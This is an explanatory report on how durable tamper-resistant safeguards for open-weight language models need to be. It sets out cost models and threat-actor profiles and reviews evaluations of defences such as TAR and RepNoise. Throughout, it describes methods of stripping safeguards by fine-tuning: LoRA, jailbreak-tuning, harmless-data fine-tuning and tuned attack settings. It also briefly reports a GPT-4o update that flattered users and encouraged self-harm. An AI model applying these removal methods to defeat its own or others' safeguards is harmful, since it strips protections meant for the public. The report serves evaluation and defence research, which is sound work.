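# How durable tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models must be to be worth having

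## Open weights, safeguards and why none is permanent

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what output it gives for each input. Some models can help with things their developers don't want them to help with, such as making a biological weapon. A safeguard is a property that the developer trains into the weights so that the model withholds such help. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activity while it runs, to undo the safeguard. Researchers have built safeguards that resist tampering to some degree, but no known safeguard resists it indefinitely. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide how much resistance makes a safeguard worth having.

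### What open release means and why people want it

Most models called "open source" are only open-weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that their developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data private. Some developers also attach licence conditions that open-source software would not normally carry, as Meta does with its Llama models. The distinction matters little for tampering, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

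Bengio and colleagues place access to models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Developers keep less control over a model as it becomes more open.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Send requests through a website or app | Can filter requests, monitor use, cut off users and replace the model |
| API (a connection for other software) | Build the model into other products | Can filter requests, monitor use, cut off users and replace the model |
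| Fine-tuning API | Retrain the model without receiving its weights | Can monitor the retraining as well as the use, and withdraw access |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model privately | Can publish a newer version and hope that users switch |
| Weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | Can publish a newer version and hope that users switch |

The case for giving up that control is serious. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open release lets people who could never spend that much build on the result. They can adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. They can also run it on their own machines, so that sensitive data never reaches another company's servers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI,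 stresses lower prices, competition and independence from any single supplier. It also argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, adds that open weights spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and laboratories.

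Open models are close behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on them have become pressing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the usual lag at several months. If a closed model acquires a dangerous capability, an open model may well have it within the following year.

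### Training, fine-tuning and the base checkpoint

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and word fragments, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment more accurately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The developer then saves the model as the base checkpoint, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions, answer questions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests.

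Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It proceeds in steps. At each fine-tuning step, the program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, with θ for the weights, one basic step is:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; B)

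Here L is the error on the batch of examples B, ∇L is the gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Researchers usually report the durability of a safeguard as the number of such steps it withstands. That number is only a rough guide to the resources needed to remove the safeguard, because a step takes more computing on a large model than on a small one, and the person doing the fine-tuning chooses the batch size and learning rate. Casper and colleagues note that researchers also use tokens, computing power and human effort as measures.

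A hospital adapting a model to its own records and an attacker removing a safeguard can both use the same fine-tuning procedure, with different training examples. A developer therefore cannot make a model impossible to fine-tune without destroying much of the value of open release. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals without the user intending it.

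Developers add many safeguards to a model only after producing its base checkpoint. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that a safeguarded model is often a modification of an underlying model that has no safeguard. If the developer also publishes the base checkpoint, as some do, a user can train it to follow instructions without encountering the finished model's refusals, so the durability of those refusals makes no difference.

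### Refusal and missing knowledge

A model may fail to give harmful help because it has learned to refuse or because it lacks the knowledge. An attacker has to overcome the refusal in the first case and supply the missing knowledge in the second.

Developers train a model to refuse using examples in which declining is the preferred response. This training changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. An attacker therefore only has to restore the model's willingness to answer, not teach it about weapons or hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) cites research that found refusals to be shallow, concentrated in the first few words of a response and in a narrow part of the model's internal activity. It adds that researchers could discover this only because they had open weights to study.

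Thinking Machines concludes that refusal is not a durable safeguard for an open release. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company therefore fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested what those versions could do. They performed about as well as existing open-weight models on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the company judged that release would add no material risk.

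Missing knowledge offers more protection in principle, and developers can produce it in two ways. Unlearning trains an already knowledgeable model to lose a particular subject. Filtering removes documents on that subject from the training data before pretraining begins, so even the base checkpoint has not learned from them. Researchers test for missing knowledge differently from refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues measured refusal by how often attempts to extract harmful answers failed, and missing knowledge by counting errors on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover neighbouring expert knowledge rather than the hazardous details themselves, so a low score is indirect evidence that the model lacks those details.

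Unlearning has so far been disappointing. Tse and colleagues write that it tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought the knowledge back. If unrelated examples can restore the knowledge, it must have remained in the weights.

Filtering looks stronger because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned, which takes data and some understanding of the subject. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, and Bengio and colleagues say it is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Thinking Machines suggests it might work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of specific findings, such as protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out for itself.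 The company calls this a hypothesis, since a model with strong general reasoning might reconstruct what the filter removed. Filtering's durability is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the best-known result to the way the tested model represents its parameters, and reports reproducing the resistance with few resources in an unfiltered model.

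Casper and colleagues note that even if filtering kept a model from learning anything about biological threats, the model could still answer questions about them when a user supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work for broad areas of science and engineering but to do little against general tendencies such as producing abusive language. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders rely on largely the same knowledge, and nobody has yet shown that a filter can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

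### Why outside controls do not survive release, and why nobody can recall the weights

Companies that host their own models also use safeguards outside the weights. Filters typically block harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. The companies may also verify who their customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If one safeguard fails, another may still catch the problem, and the company can repair the one that failed.

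These controls work because every request passes through the company's computers. Once a user has downloaded the weights, requests pass only through the user's own computer. A filter is a separate program, so the user can leave it switched off without any fine-tuning. Monitoring also ends, because the developer receives no record of what the user asks. Filters can't stop anyone determined to do without them, but Tse and colleagues see some value in publishing them alongside open models because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give honest companies a starting point for their own protections.

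The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to recall or fix the copies people already have.

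Hosting platforms can help somewhat by removing a model. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. A motivated person can still get one from somebody who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Even the signatories of the Microsoft letter, who oppose restrictions on open weights, accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

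A developer can release a model's weights at any time but can never recall them, so the work of reducing risk has to come before release. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its newest model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners examine the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and released the weights last. Such a delay gives defenders a head start but does not change what people can do with the weights after release.

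### Making removal onerous enough

After release, only the safeguards inside the weights remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can hope only to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Training put the model's knowledge and behaviour into its weights, and anyone who has the weights can keep training them. A safeguard can make this slower, more expensive or more demanding of skill and data, but it cannot prevent it.

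*Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions an early encryption method that would let only key holders modify a model. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such methods on frontier models. Casper and colleagues raise an objection in principle to the related idea of tying a model to particular hardware: if users cannot run the full model independently, the release is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

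Durability is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much money, time, skill and data it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. The definition includes usefulness because an attacker gains little from a tampered model that no longer works, and because a developer could otherwise achieve near-perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with random numbers, which would leave no model to release. Resisting an attacker who can spend a large fraction of the computing power that pretraining required adds no protection, because that attacker could instead train a model without safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues assume for this reason that an attacker will not spend that much.

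Present safeguards are far less durable than they could be in principle. Casper and colleagues caution that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it an open question whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. The answer depends partly on what the safeguard is for. A modest standard is that removal should be hard enough to deter people with little skill, who will give up if it takes more than following simple directions. A developer may instead want removal to take longer than society needs to prepare its defences against the capability. The most demanding standard is that removal should be harder for an attacker than the easiest other way of getting the same help, such as using a different model. Safeguards can also aid detection if tampering leaves signs that let others recognise a modified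 model or trace it to its source. Where a law or licence forbids removing a safeguard, its presence can also ensure that anyone who removes it does so knowingly.

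## Stating what the safeguard must withstand

A developer may want a safeguard to deter unskilled people or to give defenders an extra year. Either way, the developer has to state the aim precisely enough that a test could show the safeguard doesn't meet it. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends first turning usage policies into requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute also advises developers to specify which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. This is essential for open-weight models because no known safeguard is permanent, so every one would fail a requirement that covered all possible attackers.

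*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can compare those 15 minutes with the time a guard needs to arrive. A requirement for an AI safeguard can be just as specific if it states which capability must be withheld, from which class of actor, for how long, and with what tolerated chance of failure.

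### The four parts of a requirement

The capability needs a threshold as well as a name, because a tampered model may recover only part of what the safeguard withheld. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines durability relative to a named family of attacks F and an error level ε at which an attack counts as successful. In simplified form:

τ(F, ε) = the fewest fine-tuning steps in which any attack in F brings the model's error on the harmful task down to ε

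A guarantee of 1,000 steps means that no attack in F reaches ε in fewer than 1,000 steps. It doesn't cover attacks outside F or any preparation before the fine-tuning begins, so a developer who wants a guarantee about cost has to add the preparation separately. When a developer chooses which capability to name, Tse and colleagues recommend particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone can carry out the harm.

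The class of actor is defined by its budget (B), skill and patience. Developers rarely specify all three. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Four policies described no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Others used labels such as "terrorists" or "low to medium resourced actors". Magic's policy was more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Most major developers of open-weight models had published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

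Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, each with its own scale. Three of them correspond to skill, budget and patience:

| Level | Technical skill | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Under $1,000 | Under a day |
| 2 | Runs and controls a model independently | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week |
| 3 | Builds software and workflows around models | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month |
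| 4 | Changes a model's weights directly | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months |
| 5 | Extends what the field thought possible | Over $10 million | Over six months |

An actor has a separate level for each attribute, namely money, time, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, and access to equipment and facilities. For example, an actor can be at level 1 for money and level 4 for time.

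The costs of past attacks give some guidance on where to set B. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Setting B at $50,000 would therefore cover most plots but leave out some of the most destructive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* takes a similar approach to protecting developers' secrets about how they build models, matching five levels of security to five levels of attacker capacity.

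The period is how long after release the requirement must hold, whereas the attacker's patience limits a single attempt. A safeguard that passes on release day may fail a year later because computing has become cheaper or somebody has published a better attack. Suppose a developer expects the removal cost to halve every year and wants two years of protection against actors with $10,000. The safeguard would then have to withstand a test team with $40,000 today. A company that hosts its own model can plan less far ahead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that forecasts risk only one month ahead, since it can repair the safeguards or restrict access within that month. An open-weight developer has to plan for the whole period before it releases the model.

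The tolerated chance of failure has to take account of repeated attempts. Qi and colleagues re-ran published fine-tuning attacks on two safeguards, each five times, changing only the random element in the training. One was the safeguard that Tamirisa and colleagues had built to withhold knowledge of biological weapons. The original evaluation had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely. In the new runs, the best attempt with each of the three scored above 60% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

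1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to defeat the safeguard has a 20% chance of success, an actor who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The tolerated chance of success should therefore cover everything an actor can try within the allowed budget and time.

The number of actors matters in the same way. If twenty teams each have an independent 5% chance of defeating the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and that team can pass its version of the model on to others. Showing that a failure rate is low also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 independent attack attempts that all fail, and for a rate below 1% it would need 299. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

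### A vague requirement and its repair

A developer might begin with a requirement such as this:

> The model's safeguards must be robust enough to prevent malicious actors from using it to develop biological weapons.

No test result could clearly contradict it. If a test team removed the safeguard in a week, the developer could reply that real attackers would have less skill. A repaired version might read:

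> For two years after release, the safeguard must withstand a team with $30,000, three months and experience of running published fine-tuning software. Such a team must have no more than a 5% chance of producing a version of the model that scores above 40% on a named test of virology troubleshooting and keeps at least 90% of the original model's score on a named test of general ability.

The last condition excludes attacks that restore the dangerous knowledge but ruin the model. Most of these figures are invented, but the budget follows Clymer and colleagues, who define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. They count an effort as an attempt to cause large-scale harm only if it lasts more than two weeks. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, concerns a hosted model, but an open-weight developer could use the same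 definitions.

The test team has to resemble the attacker described in the requirement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or an easier task.

A precise requirement can still be too lenient, so Clymer and colleagues start from a risk threshold, the most expected harm the developer will accept, and work back to how much effort it must take to defeat the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that test results can support transparent release decisions once developers have set thresholds for a given level of risk.

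### Why the cheapest route decides

A safeguard can meet the repaired requirement and still fail to keep harmful help from the team, because removing the safeguard is only one way to get that help. Three prices matter:

- C, the removal cost, is the cheapest total price of undoing the safeguard.
- A, the alternative cost, is the price of getting the same harmful help without touching the safeguarded model, for example by using another model.
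- R is the price to the next user of an uncensored copy, a version from which somebody else has already removed the safeguards.

An actor can choose whichever route is cheapest. The safeguard therefore stops an actor with budget B only while:

min(C, A, R) > B

The following invented cases all concern an actor with $10,000.

| Case | C | A | R | Cheapest route | Can the actor get help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
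| 1. Weak safeguard | $2,000 | $50,000 | No copy exists | $2,000 | Yes |
| 2. C ten times higher | $20,000 | $50,000 | No copy exists | $20,000 | No |
| 3. C ten times higher again | $200,000 | $50,000 | No copy exists | $50,000 | No |
| 4. Somebody publishes a copy | $200,000 | $50,000 | $100 | $100 | Yes |
| 5. Weak safeguard, cheap alternative | $2,000 | $500 | No copy exists | $500 | Yes |
| 6. C ten times higher, cheap alternative | $20,000 | $500 | No copy exists | $500 | Yes |

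Raising C tenfold from case 1 to case 2 stops the actor, but the same increase from case 5 to case 6 has no effect on any actor, because nobody needs to pay more than $500. In general, raising the removal cost from C₁ to C₂ affects only actors whose budgets lie between min(C₁, A, R) and min(C₂, A, R). For example, the removal cost rises by $180,000 from case 2 to case 3, but this affects only actors with between $20,000 and $50,000. A developer should therefore estimate A and R before paying for a higher C.

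Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. In Case 4, once one professional team has removed a safeguard, anyone can download the modified model, including ordinary users who could never have removed the safeguard themselves. R then no longer depends on how hard the original removal was, though it is not necessarily close to zero, because running the largest models takes expensive hardware.

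### Adding no risk and preventing harm

People who call a safeguard good enough may mean either that the release adds no risk or that the safeguard prevents harm. Each claim has its own condition in the model.

A release adds no risk if it gives nobody a cheaper route than they already had. This requires only that C is at least as large as A or R. R counts only if the uncensored copy would be available without the new release, for instance because somebody has already removed the safeguards from an earlier version of the same model. An uncensored copy made from the new release is part of the risk the release adds. If the price of that copy falls below A, a release that added no risk at first begins to add some.

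Preventing harm is usually more demanding. C, A and R must all exceed B, and the developer controls only the first of these directly.

Suppose A is $500 and no copies exist. A safeguard that costs $600 to remove is enough for the release to add no risk, but anyone with $500 can still get help, so the safeguard makes a difference only to people with less than that. Now suppose A is $200,000. A release with the same safeguard would add considerable risk, and C would have to rise to $200,000 for it to add none. A safeguard that durable would also keep help from everyone with less than $200,000, as long as no cheap copy appeared. Cheap alternatives therefore make it easier to show that a release adds no risk, but they also make the safeguard less valuable.

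If A is still $200,000, a safeguard that costs $20,000 to remove would stop the actor with $10,000. But the release would add risk, because someone with $50,000 could now afford help that they couldn't afford before. A developer who reports only that the safeguard stops its chosen class of actor would miss this added risk.

Thinking Machines claimed no added risk when it compared its modified Inkling models with existing open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk an open release adds to that posed by existing alternatives. It supports assessing marginal risk to keep restrictions proportionate, but warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small additions can amount to a large one. Companies or regulators therefore first need a stable threshold for the total risk they will tolerate.

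In the cost model, the additions accumulate because each release becomes an alternative for the next. Suppose A starts at $50,000 and each new release makes the cheapest route 10% cheaper. Each developer can say that its own release changed little, but after sixteen releases A has fallen to about $9,300, which the actor with $10,000 can afford.

### What the cost model leaves out

Removing a safeguard takes time and skill as well as money. Two of Zhang's example profiles are a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000 but several months to spend, and a criminal group with at least $50,000 that wants results within a week. If both can find the necessary skill, only the group could use a removal method that costs $5,000 and takes two days, and only the researcher could use one that costs $500 and takes two months. Where such differences matter, the developer should compare money,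 time and skill separately, because an actor needs enough of all three to use a method.

Actors also misjudge costs. Some will give up on a removal they could have afforded, or never hear of a cheap alternative, so a safeguard may stop more people than the model predicts. It may also stop fewer, because developers estimate C from the cheapest attack their testers found, and a real attacker may find a cheaper one.

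Finally, removal is gradual, with no single moment at which it succeeds. An attacker may recover some of the withheld help early and more of it later, and each further week spent on removal leaves less time for the harmful project itself. Clymer and colleagues represent this with curves:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of effort, and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. The risk that a model adds is the expected annual damage with the model available minus the expected annual damage without it. Users of a hosted model may have to keep evading safeguards as they make more requests, while users of an open-weight model mainly have to remove them once. If removal takes d days, p(t) becomes roughly p(t − d).

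Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack with a model's help. Five will spend 20 days, which gives each a 1% chance of success if the model has no safeguard. The other five will spend 90 days, for a 4% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.25 a year. A safeguard that takes 30 days to remove stops the impatient five. The patient five remove it and have 60 days left, which gives each a 2% chance. Expected successes fall to 0.10 a year. Two thirds of that reduction comes from the patient five, who would count as not stopped in the simple model.

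## Measuring what it costs to remove a safeguard

A developer can estimate the removal cost C only by attacking the model. An attack that succeeds shows that C is no higher than the price of that attack, but a real attacker may still find a cheaper one. A good test therefore brings the estimate down as far as possible before release:

1. Choose attacks of different kinds.
2. Tune each attack to the model.
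3. Keep training past the length of attack that the safeguard's designers prepared for.
4. Check that the attacked model is still capable.
5. Have outsiders repeat the test.
6. Convert the cheapest successful attack into money, hours, skill and data.

### Varying and tuning the attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, was one of the first defences for large language models, a defence being a training method that makes a safeguard harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard. The training program simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, measures how much of the withheld ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It does this hundreds of times. With θ for the weights, the program looks for the θ that minimises:

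λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR penalizes what the simulated attack recovers, and E averages that penalty over several kinds of attack. L_retain penalizes the model for getting worse at harmless tasks. The two λs set how much each penalty counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using up to 26 attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. Under attack, the TAR model averaged 35% on biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. TAR did less to protect refusals. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, then revised the claim to hundreds.

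Averaging the results hid the attacks that worked. Qi and colleagues point out that the original biosecurity test used 28 attacks, 20 of which ran the same procedure on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, and LoRA largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 28%. That looks like near-total protection, but an attacker needs only one attack that works.

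An attack's settings mattered as much as its type. When Qi and colleagues made a routine change to the training schedule of an attack that had occasionally failed, it recovered most of the knowledge every time, with about the same amount of computing. They suspect that TAR had worked mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable.

Testers therefore have to search for effective attack settings, as an attacker would. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. Each model faced nine attacks, some using harmless data, others using harmful data, and one altering the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For every pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging. An automated judge rated the answers from 0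 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they met a harmful request.

On every model, at least one attack raised this harmfulness score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning that borrows from the trick prompts people use on hosted models, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 without it, so simple attacks did nearly as well once a program had tuned their settings. Preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

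Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models that already followed instructions. CTRL and T-Vaccine still let harmfulness reach 0.70 or more on the Llama models, and they cut those models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 0.4 to below 0.1.

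Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Booster, once tuned against this attack, cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. But both defences they tuned this way still let harmfulness reach at least 0.82 under a full-strength LoRA attack. Booster might therefore help against careless fine-tuning, but the weaker test doesn't give a useful estimate of C for someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

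### Training past the defence's budget

TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, but a real attacker can train for much longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found that each prepares a model for a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few steps or moves the weights only a short distance. Once the developer has chosen a defence and released the model, the attacker decides how long to train.

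To see what longer training does, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs. Each run consisted of three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run and attacked undefended copies of the models the same way for comparison.

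All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended models. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where after three passes the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

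The results varied more than the figure of 72 out of 72 suggests. The smallest rise was 0.022, which hardly counts as a successful attack. VAA, a defence that concentrates on the refusals a model is most likely to lose, kept the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 in all three runs. But each run used a single random seed and the same dataset, and nobody searched for the best settings, so a determined attacker might do better.

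Longer training costs more, so a defence that forced attackers to train ten times as long would raise C even if it eventually failed. Testers can only find out whether a defence does this by continuing the attack until the result stops changing. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack, a check taken from earlier research on adversarial attacks. If the longer attack does more damage, the original test stopped too soon. They also warn against estimating the minimum cost from the early part of a long run, since an attacker planning a short run would choose a different training schedule.

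### Checking that the attacked model still works

Fine-tuning that makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests can also make it less able to help. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if the model's score for general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. When they removed that limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

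Some defences let the attacker restore harmful behaviour but try to make the model lose its general ability in the process. One of them, CTRAP, had limited success on Zephyr in tests by Zloczower and colleagues. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. VAA had more of this effect on Qwen3-8B, although it was not designed to damage an attacked model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

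A defence can also damage the model before anyone attacks it. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on their general test, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Qi and colleagues found that its accuracy on school mathematics problems had dropped from 74% to 5%, and that it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" The Zephyr model that VAA successfully defended started with a general score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Testers therefore need the original model's score as well as the scores just before and after the attack. Otherwise they may call a defence durable when the model simply has less ability left for an attacker to recover.

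### Having outsiders repeat the test

Developers test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

Some of this gap comes from ordinary mistakes. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's internal activity towards random noise when it processes harmful material. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after being fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, and that the attack code contained a bug. When they repeated the attack using widely used training software, with the same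 data and main settings, the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues found a problem with TAR before doing any fine-tuning. An early version scored 24% on the biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, the score rose above 45%, so the model still had much of the knowledge. The developers later released a version without this weakness, but that version often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

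Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the developers had claimed to resist, and they consulted the developers to make sure they had reproduced the methods correctly. Their results are therefore evidence against the developers' own claims, but an attacker has no reason to use only those attacks.

### Harmless fine-tuning and filtered training data

Testers should also fine-tune the model on harmless data. If that removes the safeguard, honest users will remove it by accident, and attackers can remove it without collecting any harmful examples. RepNoise failed this test after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on material that the defence was not meant to affect and recovered most of the withheld biosecurity knowledge.

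The best results so far come from models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version of this filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

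O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the filtered models on the subject that had been filtered out of their pretraining data. They ran four attacks, two with LoRA and two that changed all the weights. Each attack made two passes through 24,453 documents on the subject, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining.

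The same kind of fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. This gives filtering a considerable practical advantage, because a company could adapt a filtered model to its own documents without weakening the safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice biosecurity test, well above chance. So when they measured the missing knowledge, they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone and ran a second version of the test in which the model didn't see the options side by side.

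O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models still answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model, even with both defences, resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right documents could also read them without a model, so the model's help may add little.

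How far the result extends to leading models is also uncertain, because the researchers trained theirs only until the unfiltered version scored about 50% on the biosecurity test. As noted in the first section, a model that reasons better might reconstruct what the filter removed, and it is disputed whether the missing data explains the resistance at all.

### From steps to dollars

The number of fine-tuning steps is only a rough guide to how much computing an attack needs. Qi and colleagues estimated that two attacks on TAR, each 1,000 steps long, took about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 8.9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The second used twice as many examples in each step. They estimated that an attack on RepNoise took 2,500 steps but only 9.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, a tenth of what the larger TAR attack needed.

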